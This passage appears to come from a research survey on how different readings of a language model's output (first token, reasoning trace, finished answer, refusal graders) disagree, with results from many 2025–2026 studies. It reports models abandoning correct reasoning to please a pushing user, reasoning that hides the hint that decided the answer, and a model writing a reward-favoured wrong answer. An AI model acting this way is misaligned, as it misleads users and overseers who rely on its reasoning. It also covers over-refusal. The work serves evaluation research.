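When a prompt asks for the answer first, a left-to-right model has to choose it before writing any reasoning. Diffusion language models, such as DiffusionGemma, start with a passage of blanks or random tokens and fill in many positions over a series of rounds. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) compared the two designs on such prompts and found that the left-to-right models became much less accurate, while the diffusion models kept their accuracy. The diffusion models settle the tokens they are most confident about first, so they can leave a difficult answer until they have filled in the reasoning below it.

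DiffusionGemma's change of answer from 9 to 8, described earlier, is an example of an early answer that did not fix the finished one. The question was how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* found that in the third round the model gave roughly equal weight to one-digit and two-digit answers, with 12 the leading two-digit candidate. It favoured 9 in the fourth round and corrected it to 8 within three more. The count is 9 only if 400 itself is included.

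The model doesn't always revise a bad opening. The researchers also saw it lock in an answer before its reasoning was complete. This was common when a new answer would have had a different number of tokens and so shifted all the text after it.

Other diffusion models can't change a token once they settle it, and they may settle the answer too early even when it appears at the end of the reply. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tracked the order in which LLaDA-8B filled in its replies to mathematics problems. With room for 512 tokens, the model settled the answer before most of the reasoning printed above it in 73.9% of replies. Making it fill in the text roughly from left to right raised its accuracy by 8.1 percentage points. A third model, Dream-7B, usually settled its answers after the reasoning on the same problems.

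The researchers then tested whether settling the answer early caused errors. They gave three models 640 arithmetic questions with four options each, reserved one position for the answer letter, and kept that position blank until halfway through generation. For comparison, they delayed a reasoning token that the model would otherwise have settled at about the same time as the answer.

| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
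|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped all three models more than delaying a reasoning token did, so settling the answer early itself reduced their accuracy. Reserving a position for the letter made the models settle it much earlier than in ordinary replies, so delaying the answer might help less if no position were reserved.

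In a diffusion model, the opening of the finished text may depend on the reasoning that appears below it, so an evaluator who wants the model's early answer has to record the intermediate rounds of generation. A left-to-right model can delay its answer in a similar way only by writing the reasoning first.

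## Whether the final answer follows the reasoning before it

When a model reasons before answering, its final answer can draw on all of that reasoning. An evaluator who reads only the final answer assumes that it matches the conclusion of the reasoning. On mathematics problems, it nearly always does if nobody interferes. The two match much less reliably when a user argues with the model or a researcher edits the reasoning, and the final answer can then be either worse or better than the reasoning.

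*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* compares the answer a model reaches in its thinking, the block of reasoning before the reply, with the answer in the reply. Qwen3-4B and three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 worked on problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. The thinking reached the right answer but the reply gave a wrong one in at most 0.7% of cases, and the reverse happened in at most 1.9%.

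The researchers then put a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the thinking and let the model continue. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek models now gave the right answer after wrong thinking in 55–78% of cases. In one case, the thinking ended with $20 and the reply gave the correct $18 without mentioning a correction. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly in 42.7% of cases and silently in 20.1%.

Silent recovery also occurred on new, unpublished problems, so memorised answers don't explain it. It persisted when the researchers hid the question and left the model only its corrupted reasoning, although that text may still have contained the numbers needed to redo the calculation. In these cases, the final answer was a better guide to the model's ability than the reasoning was.

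### When a user pushes back

The opposite failure, right reasoning followed by a wrong answer, becomes more common when someone challenges the model's answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without giving new evidence, repeating the question each time. The challenges included expressions of doubt, appeals to emotion, expert opinion and majority opinion, and suggestions of a specific wrong answer.

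In one conversation, Qwen3-32B correctly answered C to a question about where tonsillar tissue is found. The user then asked, "Are you sure?" In its thinking, the model worked through the options again and concluded that the answer was C, but it answered D in its reply.

To count such cases, the researchers gave a judge model only the thinking and had it extract the answer reached there. They looked at the first time each initially correct answer became wrong, and checked whether the thinking still supported the right answer. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B on 700 general-knowledge questions and 700 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The counts in the fourth column are calculated from the published percentages.

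| Questions | Thinking mode | First changes to a wrong answer | Reasoning still right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 67 | 34 | 50.7% |
| General knowledge | Off | 179 | 23 | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 40 | 20 | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 82 | 12 | 14.6% |

The 50% is a share of only the answers that changed. Correct reasoning came before a first wrong answer on 34 of the 700 general-knowledge questions, or about 5%, over as many as eight challenges.

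The counts support a weaker claim than Li and colleagues' conclusion that thinking in a separate block creates the gap between reasoning and answer. On the general-knowledge questions, turning thinking on raised the number of wrong answers after right reasoning from 23 to 34. It also cut ordinary capitulation, where the reasoning was wrong or reached no clear conclusion, from 156 cases to 33. Most of the rise in the share of changed answers that followed right reasoning therefore comes from the drop in ordinary capitulation.

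Results for other models cover too few changes to settle the matter. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-OSS-20B, which also reasons in a separate block, still had the right answer in its reasoning in 9 of 17 changes. Gemma 4 31B, which reasoned within its reply because the researchers had turned its thinking mode off, did so in 2 of 9. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B did so in 8 of 25 changes (32%). A smaller gap makes sense there because the answer is the last step of the calculation.

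A second judge, GPT-4o, mostly agreed with the first judge's labels. It read the reasoning in 100 of the cases labelled as right reasoning with a wrong answer. It extracted the same letter in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and chose a different letter in one. But both judges read at most 6,000 characters of each trace. If longer traces were cut at the end, both judges would have missed any change of conclusion in the part removed.

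### The probabilities at the answer position

Li and colleagues also examined the point where Qwen3-32B was about to write its answer letter. In 83.8% of the cases with right reasoning and a wrong answer, the most probable letter at that point was the correct one, with an average probability of 0.82. This share ranged from 83.8% to 91.2% across different wordings just before the letter, including the model's own.

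The model nevertheless wrote a different letter. The failures were concentrated in turns where the user had named a wrong letter, so Li and colleagues think the user's suggestion overrode the reasoning as the model generated its full reply. Random sampling may account for some cases. A letter with a probability of 0.18 will sometimes come up, and the researchers had selected the replies with a wrong letter.

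For an evaluator, this reverses the problem with forced reads at the start of a reply. A score based on the probabilities after the reasoning would usually have recorded the correct answer and fairly measured what the model could work out, even though the user received the wrong answer.

When a model's reasoning and final answer disagreed, Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer to match the reasoning, but this spoiled more answers than it corrected. On the general-knowledge questions, it corrected 13% of the rewritten answers and spoiled 56%, lowering overall accuracy by 2.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, it corrected 19% and spoiled 35%. The researchers think this happened because the model, under pressure, discusses the user's wrong option in its reasoning as well as the right one, so the rewritten answer often picked up the wrong option.

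### When the last line contradicts the steps

A final answer can also depart from correct reasoning because the model copies the last answer stated in the text. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) had models answer GSM8K problems after giving them a complete worked solution to each. The steps were correct, but the closing line, "The answer is X", gave a wrong number.

| Model | Accuracy, right closing line | Accuracy, wrong closing line | Followed the wrong line |
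|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Phi-4 14B | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96% | 94% | 1% |

The smaller models mostly followed the closing line, while the largest almost always followed the steps. The table exaggerates the trend somewhat, because Garcia used a more forceful closing line for some of the small models. With the plainer line, Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong answer 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion.

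The position of the wrong answer mattered as much as its content. When Garcia moved it from the end of the solution to a heading above the question, the 7B model followed it only 2% of the time. Qwen 2.5 3B followed a wrong answer about as often after its own solutions (69%) as after supplied ones (63%). Instruction tuning is not the main cause, since the version of Qwen 2.5 7B without it followed the wrong answer 90% of the time.

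The small models tended to repeat an answer once a closing line stated it, but they still needed the earlier steps to reach a correct one. Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5 3B after each step of its own solutions and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 2% after the first step, 27% after the third and 56% with the whole solution.

### What this means for earlier corruption tests

If a model mostly copies its final answer from the last line of its reasoning, a test that corrupts reasoning steps will show that the last line matters, no matter where the model did the calculation.

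In Garcia's experiments with Qwen 2.5 3B, corrupting the last third of the worked solutions lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. After Garcia removed the sentence that stated the answer, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the conclusion that the late steps did the computation had depended on that sentence.

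Removing that sentence can have side effects. When one filler sentence replaced it, Qwen 2.5 7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. A different filler avoided this, but the model's accuracy on uncorrupted solutions still fell from 60.6% to 27.3%.

Garcia uses the result to challenge the 2023 tests by Lanham and colleagues, but it only partly applies to them. In their mistake experiment, as in those of Silver and colleagues and of Jia and Mu, the model itself wrote everything after the error, so it could not copy a closing line that the researchers had left in place or altered. The criticism applies more strongly to tests that give the model a complete edited chain of reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a version implying the opposite answer, some answers may have changed because the model copied a stated conclusion, not because it followed the false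 steps.

Garcia proposes three safeguards that take little effort. Researchers should check that the model can't answer from the question alone, report where the reasoning states its answer, and corrupt the beginning, middle and end of the reasoning separately.

### A verdict token written after the reasoning

Many judge models write an explanation first and then fill in a verdict field. An evaluator might hope to measure the judge's confidence by the probability of the verdict token. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tried this with judges that check claims against evidence and give one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough information.

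Xu wanted to know whether "conflicting" had been a close second when a judge wrongly chose "supported" or "refuted". Xu found no sign of this in gpt-oss-120b's probabilities. Across 279 responses, the verdict the model wrote had a median probability of 1.000 and never less than 0.99998. In 57 responses, the model chose "supported" or "refuted" although the dataset's label was "conflicting", and "conflicting" was not among the 20 most probable tokens in any of them.

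The required format put the reasoning field before the verdict field. By the time the model reached the verdict, its reasoning had already stated or implied one, and the verdict token just repeated it. A model that has just written "the evidence refutes the claim" will give "refuted" nearly all the probability, even if the decision was close. The probability therefore measures how well the verdict fits the reasoning before it, and is a poor measure of how sure the judge was.

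The order of the fields may not be the only cause. In an earlier version, Xu asked for a single letter with no reasoning field, and the other verdict letters still had probabilities below one in ten billion. Most of the most likely alternatives were punctuation and fragments of words, so Xu could not use that version to measure the choice between verdicts either.

Xu found better evidence by asking the judges a separate question. On 150 claims labelled "conflicting", GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side 44 times and Claude Sonnet 5 45 times. In a new conversation, Xu gave each judge the same claim and evidence and asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of its 44 claims and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of its 45, quoting passages on both sides. On claims where they had correctly picked a side, they answered yes only 7.5% and 11.6%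 of the time, respectively.

In another test, the judges listed the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 27 of the "conflicting" claims, and in 18 of these its list included evidence against the side it picked. Claude Sonnet 5 picked a side on 33, and its list included evidence against that side in 23.

Not all of these cases are contradictions, because a judge can reasonably list counterevidence and then decide that the other side outweighs it. Whether they are errors depends on the dataset's labels, which Xu did not have people confirm. But the judges had instructions not to reduce a conflicting case to one side, with three worked examples. On many of these claims, they could identify the conflict but still gave a verdict that did not reflect it.

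### Answer thrashing

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a more visible split between reasoning and answer, which it calls answer thrashing. The model works out one answer but repeatedly writes another. In an example from training, the model was given a geometry problem whose correct answer is 24. It calculated 24 several times and wrote 48 each time. In its reasoning it wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident." In its final reply, it derived 24 in one sentence and gave 48 as the boxed answer in the next.

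In this case, the model answered 48 because the answer key used in training wrongly listed that number, so the model had received more reward for writing it. Anthropic's researchers traced the answer to an internal feature associated with saying "48", which was already active while the model processed the problem statement. By measuring that feature, an evaluator could have predicted the finished answer before the reasoning began, even though the reasoning then reached a different, correct result.

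Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts. This was about 70% less frequent than in the training of Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for that model. In most cases the model recovered and gave the correct output, but occasionally it stopped and returned an empty answer.

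In the later document, Anthropic now suggests that memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing, with or without a wrong label, because it occurred on variable names in code as well as on answers. Anthropic does not expect thrashing to be common in real use. The cases matter mainly because they show that a trained habit can determine the final answer even when the model has written that the answer is wrong.

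### Reasoning that leaves out what decided the answer

A final answer can agree with the reasoning and still depend on something the reasoning never mentions. In the planted-hint results given earlier, from Chen, Benton and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged about 25% of hints. Arcuschin and colleagues found much lower rates of unfaithfulness with their paired questions, at most 13.49%, because they counted only strong biases on ordinary factual questions.

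A newer study, *Lie to Me* (2026), gave 12 open-weight reasoning models questions with hints, then searched both the thinking and the reply that users see for words that referred to the hint. On average, such words appeared in the thinking in about 87.5% of cases and in the reply in 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

The 87.5% comes from a keyword search that counts any mention of a hint, including one that rejects it, so it doesn't mean that reasoning models have become more than three times as faithful since 2025. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a follow-up, distinguishes such acknowledgement from faithfulness, which requires the text to reflect what drove the answer. It also restricts its analysis to the 10,506 replies, out of about 35,000, in which the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The large difference between thinking and reply is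 still informative because the same keyword search produced both figures.

Reasoning can also stay almost the same while the answer changes. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed eight models a document that contradicted a fact and varied the instructions about whether to trust the document. In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two instructions. The reasoning in these pairs scored 0.784 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.817 for pairs with the same answer and 0.140 for unrelated reasoning.

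In one pair, a document described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted this once and rejected it once. Both times its reasoning mentioned his astronomy, his comet and his guitar teaching.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The similarity measure mostly captures subject matter, so two arguments about the same person will score highly even if they support opposite answers. The instructions also differed, and a model told to rely on its own knowledge could justifiably give a different answer from the same facts. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its answer.

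Other researchers have counted outright mismatches between reasoning and answer. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested 12 open models on 7,186 problems, with and without a flawed argument inserted into the reasoning. A model passed on a problem only if it met all three conditions:

- its ordinary reasoning and answer supported the same conclusion, or it explained the change
- the same was true after the researchers inserted the flawed argument
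- the insertion changed the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer

By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning and the answer did not match. Failures were most common in mathematics and programming. A model also fails if it recovers from the flawed argument without saying so and gives the right answer, as the DeepSeek models did on most GSM8K problems with inserted errors. The 49.7% rate comes from tests that interfered with the reasoning, so ordinary replies would probably show far fewer mismatches. Han and colleagues also found that accuracy was a poor guide to faithfulness once they had accounted for differences between models and tasks.

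### What a grader of finished answers would miss

A grader who compares final answers with a key will mark some of these failures correct and others wrong, but can't tell what caused the errors.

| Failure | What the grader records |
|---|---|
| Right reasoning, wrong answer under pressure | An error that looks like a change of mind |
| Wrong reasoning, right answer | A success |
| A wrong closing line copied over correct steps | An error that looks like a failure to calculate |
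| A judge picks a side despite conflicting evidence | A confident verdict, marked wrong only if the key says "conflicting" |
| Answer thrashing | An error or a missing answer, or a success if the model recovers |
| An unmentioned hint decides the answer | A success if the hint was right, otherwise an unexplained error |

In opinion surveys and many safety tests there is no answer key, so the grader would miss the errors too.

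If the evaluator can see the reasoning, a second grader can extract its conclusion without seeing the final answer, and the evaluator can then compare that conclusion with the answer. This would expose the first three failures and most thrashing. It would not expose an unmentioned hint, because in that case the reasoning and the answer agree. To find one, the evaluator has to run the question with and without the hint and check whether the answer changes.

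Open contradictions are also a minority of the mismatches found inside models. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined about 168,000 reasoning steps at which the text did not match an internal signal of the model's answer. Contradictory states made up 15.5% of these mismatches. The largest group, at 58.0%, was steps that the paper calls confabulated, many of which read like normal reasoning. Replacing the text of confabulated steps left the accuracy of the final answers essentially unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. A grader could read such steps closely, find nothing wrong with them, and still be mistaken about whether they helped to produce the answer.

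## Which reading predicts safe or unsafe behaviour

Letter scores are a poor guide to what a model will do when someone makes a harmful request, because they measure what the model knows and reveal little about whether it would refuse. The opening of an ordinary reply usually shows whether the model is refusing, but only the finished text shows whether it gave harmful content.

### Hazardous knowledge with and without answer letters

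*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compares first-token letter scores with whether open-ended replies contain refusal phrases. Epifantsev and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the 3,668 hazardous-knowledge questions in WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). The multiple-choice prompts told the models to output only a letter. For the open-ended version, they removed the options, reworded 830 questions that depended on them, and sampled ten replies per question from Llama and eight from Qwen.

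Llama refused in 3,713 of its 36,680 open-ended replies (10.1%) and Qwen in 375 of 29,344 (1.3%). In the lettered form, the top token was almost always a letter, even on questions that Llama refused in at least six of its ten open-ended replies. An evaluator with only the lettered results would see almost no refusals from either model and would miss the eightfold difference in their open-ended refusal rates.

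Choosing the right letter did not predict refusal either. Llama was about as accurate on the questions it usually refused in open-ended form as on those it never refused, and in some subjects it was more accurate on the refused ones. The correlation between choosing the right letter and the number of refusals was not statistically significant.

A WMDP letter score measures a model's knowledge, not its willingness to share it. A low score isn't evidence of good safety training, because the model may not know the answers.

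This evidence comes from comparing questions within each model. Testing whether letter scores predict refusal rates across models would take many more than two.

### The evidence inside the model

Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens, a small translator trained for each layer, to estimate which token the model would produce if processing stopped at that layer. They tracked the correct letter in the lettered form and a typical first token of a refusal in the open-ended form. The refusal token was "I" for Llama, as in "I cannot", and "I" or "As" for Qwen.

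| Layers over which the probability rises | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter, lettered form | 15–18 | 22–25 |
| Refusal token, open-ended form | 11–25 | 16–35 |

The answer letter became probable within about four layers, whether or not the model usually refused the open-ended question. The refusal token's probability stayed near zero throughout the lettered format, but rose over 15 to 20 layers in the open-ended one. The researchers trained a separate lens for each format, which could account for some of the difference.

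The researchers also calculated a refusal direction, the average difference between a model's activations on prompts it refused and on prompts it answered. They compared this direction with the activations on each question using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are unrelated. For questions that Llama usually refused, the similarity was 0.11–0.12 in open-ended form and about a third of that, 0.035–0.038, in lettered form. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03, so the lettered questions were almost indistinguishable from harmless prompts by this measure.

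Plainly harmful prompts scored about 0.34, three times as high as the open-ended questions, so WMDP may be a mild test of willingness even without its multiple-choice options. Qwen's scores were in the same order, but they support this only weakly because they were all close to zero and covered only 67 refused questions.

To test whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal, the researchers switched off the ten attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to the answer letters. In Llama, the correct letter's probability fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the refusal token's rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads had little effect. This suggests that choosing a letter and refusing compete, but the effect was small, and Llama would still usually have chosen a letter. In Qwen, the refusal token's probability stayed near zero.

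The instruction to give only a letter seems to affect refusals more than the options themselves do. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the refusal token, "I", had a probability of about 0.5 when the prompt included the options but not the instruction, and about 0.05 when it included both. The 0.5 may include replies such as "I think the answer is B", because the researchers had confirmed that "I" usually signals a refusal only for open-ended replies. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend running open-ended questions alongside any multiple-choice safety test.

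### Bias and sycophancy in two formats

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras compared lettered and open-ended questions on other safety properties, including sycophancy, which here means agreeing with an opinion the user has expressed. Five models answered 220 matched questions in both forms, once in a single call and once through a set-up that combined three answers, giving 4,400 results.

| Test | Questions | Lettered | Open-ended | Difference |
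|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (answers that resist it) | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The models looked safer but less knowledgeable in open-ended form. However, as noted earlier for BBQ, the two formats had different graders, and a lenient judge model would raise the open-ended safety scores even if the models behaved identically. A language model audited the grades of 30 open-ended BBQ replies and found none that were lenient, but Gringras says a blinded regrade by people would be a stronger check.

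Some of the MMLU gap came from questions that made little sense without their options. Removing three of them reduced the gap in the single-call results from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

The format also changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 42.1% on the lettered sycophancy questions, but GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and Opus 75.0% on the open-ended versions. Gringras suggests that listing the agreeable answer as an option may make a model more likely to choose it, but did not test this.

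Gringras took both sets of scores from written replies, so the experiment doesn't compare first-token scores with finished answers.

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Fake Alignment*, had earlier found a much larger gap in 14 models. They wrote questions on fairness, personal harm, legality, privacy and social ethics. On average across the published scores, the models gave safe open-ended replies 94.7% of the time but passed only 50.9% of the multiple-choice versions. The chat model MOSS-SFT scored 94.7% on the open-ended questions and 10.7% on the multiple-choice versions.

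The researchers concluded that many models had memorised the style of a safe reply without learning what makes it safe. They trained two models on the safe open-ended answers. Both then scored 100% on the open-ended questions, but their scores on the lettered versions changed by only +12 and −4 points. On science questions, the average gap between the formats was only about 5 points, which suggests that the models could generally handle lettered questions.

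The pass rule may explain part of the safety gap. A model passed a lettered safety question only if it chose the safe option in every order the researchers tried. A model that always chose the first option would fail every question, even with no preference for unsafe answers. The paper describes this rule only for the safety questions, so the science results don't rule out position bias.

Choosing an unsafe option in a test also differs from writing unsafe text for a user. It could be closer to an agent selecting from a list of actions. That is one of the uses where the right reading depends on the product.

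### Graders that search for refusal phrases

Open-ended safety results depend heavily on the grader. The cheapest kind searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts everything else as compliance. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked this method, and a model trained to recognise refusals, against human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. These counts follow from the published rates:

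| Grader | Refusals found, of 94 | Other replies labelled as refusals, of 106 | Measured refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94 | 0 | 47.0% |
| Phrase matching | 53 | 4 | 28.5% |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 87 | 13 | 50.0% |

Phrase matching missed 41 refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly, so it would have made them look far more willing to help with harmful requests than they were. The trained judge mistook some refusals for compliance and some compliance for refusals, and these errors largely cancelled out in the overall rate.

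Such errors can change a study's conclusions. An earlier version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* used phrase-based grading on two sets of prompts that test whether models refuse the right requests. After switching to a judge model, Gringras found that the old grader would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, a 14.2-point fall on one measure for DeepSeek became a 3.6-point rise, and the measured rate at which information leaked between steps of a task fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.

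The two graders had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35 over 11,622 replies. A second judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the first judge on 94.7% of the sampled labels that Gringras could compare (kappa 0.86). This suggests that the choice of judge model matters less than the choice between phrase matching and reading the content, though both judges could still be wrong where they agree.

Counting harmful words can be a worse test of safety than counting refusal phrases. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a score that rises with words such as "harm" and "illegal". A clear refusal scored 30 because its explanation used these words, while a dangerous answer that avoided every listed word would score 0.

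*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching as a way to measure over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). In fine-tuned Gemma models, phrase matching usually found more over-refusals than LlamaGuard-3, a classifier that looks for harmful content. But a refusal of a harmless request isn't harmful, so a classifier trained to recognise refusals is a better comparison. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) made that comparison on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. The classifier WildGuard agreed with the human labels on 96.3% of replies, and phrase matching agreed on 90.0%.

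### When graders that read the content disagree

Graders that read the content agree well about over-refusal but much less about harmful compliance. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), results from different graders correlated at 0.990 for over-refusal and 0.356 for harmful compliance. The graders disagreed mostly about replies with partial disclaimers, indirect help or an opening safety warning. In many of these replies, the opening and the rest suggest different verdicts, so the graders are least reliable when the choice between reading the first token and reading the finished answer matters most.

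Judges can disagree about individual replies and still produce similar overall rates. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared its main compliance judge with three others, which agreed with it on 85–91% of replies to harmful requests. On a separate set of harmful requests, the rate of harmful compliance under the tested defence was 2.0–2.8%, depending on the judge.

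Written rules can settle many mixed cases in advance. The judge in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) applies two rules that don't depend on how the reply opens. It counts a disclaimer followed by usable harmful content as compliance, and a reply that discusses the topic but leaves out the usable details as a refusal.

For harmless requests, the grader also needs a rule for replies that sound helpful but withhold what the user asked for. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, had people label 550 replies to harmless requests that looked harmful. WildGuard agreed with the human labels with a kappa of 0.60, while a judge model told to treat such evasive replies as refusals reached 0.81.

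Some replies neither refuse nor comply. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, gave four models 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, and a judge model labelled each reply as refused, complied or unclear. Aya-23-8B refused 83 requests in English and 5 in Somali, and complied with 17 in English and 4 in Somali. The other 91 Somali replies were unclear, often because they were incoherent or in the wrong language. A grader that counted every reply other than a refusal as compliance would report 95 unsafe Somali replies instead of 4.

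### Where the refusal comes in a response

Safety training examples usually put the refusal first. Kim and Kim used phrase matching on a public set of 2,163 training responses and found that 1,922 (89%) opened with a refusal and then explained it.

The refusals that Epifantsev and colleagues collected usually opened the same way. Of Llama's open-ended refusals to WMDP questions, 99.5% began with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other replies. For Qwen, 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other replies began with "I" or "As". The refusal percentages are high partly because the grader searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and could miss refusals worded differently.

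The opening token is a less reliable sign of refusal when refusals are rare. Going by these figures, about 87% of the Llama replies that began with "I" were refusals, compared with about 60% of the Qwen replies that began with "I" or "As". Only a small share of Qwen's ordinary replies began with those words, but Qwen refused so rarely that they still made up about 40% of the replies that did.

The first few tokens predict behaviour better than the first token alone. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to make models refuse the same requests in sampled replies as they do under greedy decoding. The system starts a greedy reply and compares its opening with a list of refusal openings learned for that model. If the opening stays consistent with a refusal, the user gets the greedy reply. Otherwise, the system discards it and samples a reply as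 usual.

Across seven models and 2,650 prompts, the models kept 98.3% of their greedy refusals with this method, up from 91.9% without it. The method did about as well as a version that checked the whole greedy reply before deciding. It used ordinary sampling for at least 98.1% of the prompts that the models would answer.

An evaluator could use such a check to estimate refusal rates with little compute, but would have to learn a new list of openings for each model. Howard and colleagues also limited replies to 128 tokens, so their results provide little evidence about harmful content that comes later. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, 30 of the 70 harmful ones opened with a refusal.

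### What an opening refusal teaches a model

Kim and Kim tested whether the refusal's position in training examples affects what a model learns. They trained four base models, with no previous instruction tuning, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. They placed the refusal statement at the beginning, middle or end of the safety responses, or removed it and kept only the explanation. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B answered requests from two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

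| Refusal statement in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| In the middle | 3%, 3% | 58%, 52% |
| At the end | 2%, 4% | 60%, 54% |
| None, explanation only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |

Putting the refusal first made the model refuse many more harmless requests, with little gain in safety. The other three models showed the same overall pattern.

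Kim and Kim think stock refusals teach models to react to surface features such as single words. In one test, they added refusal statements only to training responses whose requests contained the word "shoot". The resulting model answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, such as how to shoot a good photo. Models trained with the statements attached to other words answered 88–90% of them. The test used only 50 such questions, but the researchers found similar drops for four other words.

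An early refusal may therefore predict that the model won't help, but may not show that the model recognised a danger. To find out whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, an evaluator has to test both kinds.

Conversely, a safe reply from a model trained only on explanations can be misclassified as unsafe. When asked how to blow up a house, one such model began by saying that this is "highly illegal and dangerous" and gave no instructions. The reply contains no stock refusal phrase, so both a check of the opening and a phrase-based grader could count it as compliance.

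### Extending refusals deeper into a reply

Safety training acts most strongly on the first few tokens of a reply. To extend its effect, researchers have also trained models to refuse partway through a reply. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) propose checks while the model writes, which require no retraining.

In one version, the system pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model then writes up to 20 more tokens. If they contain a refusal, the system shows the refusal and ends the reply. If not, the system discards them and continues the original reply.

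The other version uses a probe to read the activations at the inserted marker. The researchers trained these probes on examples taken every 25 tokens from harmful and harmless conversations. Across several model families, the probes classified more than 99.5% of the validation examples correctly and did better than probes that read the last token the model had written.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's activations separated harmful from harmless conversations poorly at the start of the reply and better as the reply grew longer. A reading taken at the first token may therefore miss harm that is detectable later in the reply.

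Defences of this kind also make the opening a worse guide to the complete reply, because a protected model could start to comply and then refuse. A first-token score would count the reply as compliant, while a search for refusal phrases would count it as safe even if harmful text came before the refusal. With checks every 100 tokens, someone reading a streamed reply could see up to about 100 tokens of harmful text before it stopped.

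### Comparing each reading with logged behaviour

None of these studies compared its scores with what the same model did for real users. A direct test would start with a sample of logged requests from a deployed product, with personal details removed, and the responses users received. People would label each response for harmful content and unnecessary refusal.

The evaluator would then run the same version of the model on the same requests and record each reading separately. The readings would include the probability of opening with a refusal, the opening verdict and the finished text of several sampled replies, graded by content. If a request could be rewritten as a multiple-choice question, the evaluator would also record a letter score. The evaluator would then compare how well each reading predicted the harmful responses in the log.

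The finished text would have an advantage in this test, because the logged response is another finished reply to the same request. The evaluator would mainly learn how much accuracy they lose by using readings that take less compute. A harder test would use a model's pre-release scores on standard safety questions to predict how often users later received harmful content. Real conversations may be longer and include system prompts, tools and filters, so even a careful reading of finished test replies could predict that rate poorly.

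A reading might also rank requests well within one model but rank different models poorly, so the test should measure both. Testing how well it ranks models would require many models, because with only five, a correlation between test scores and logged harm would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

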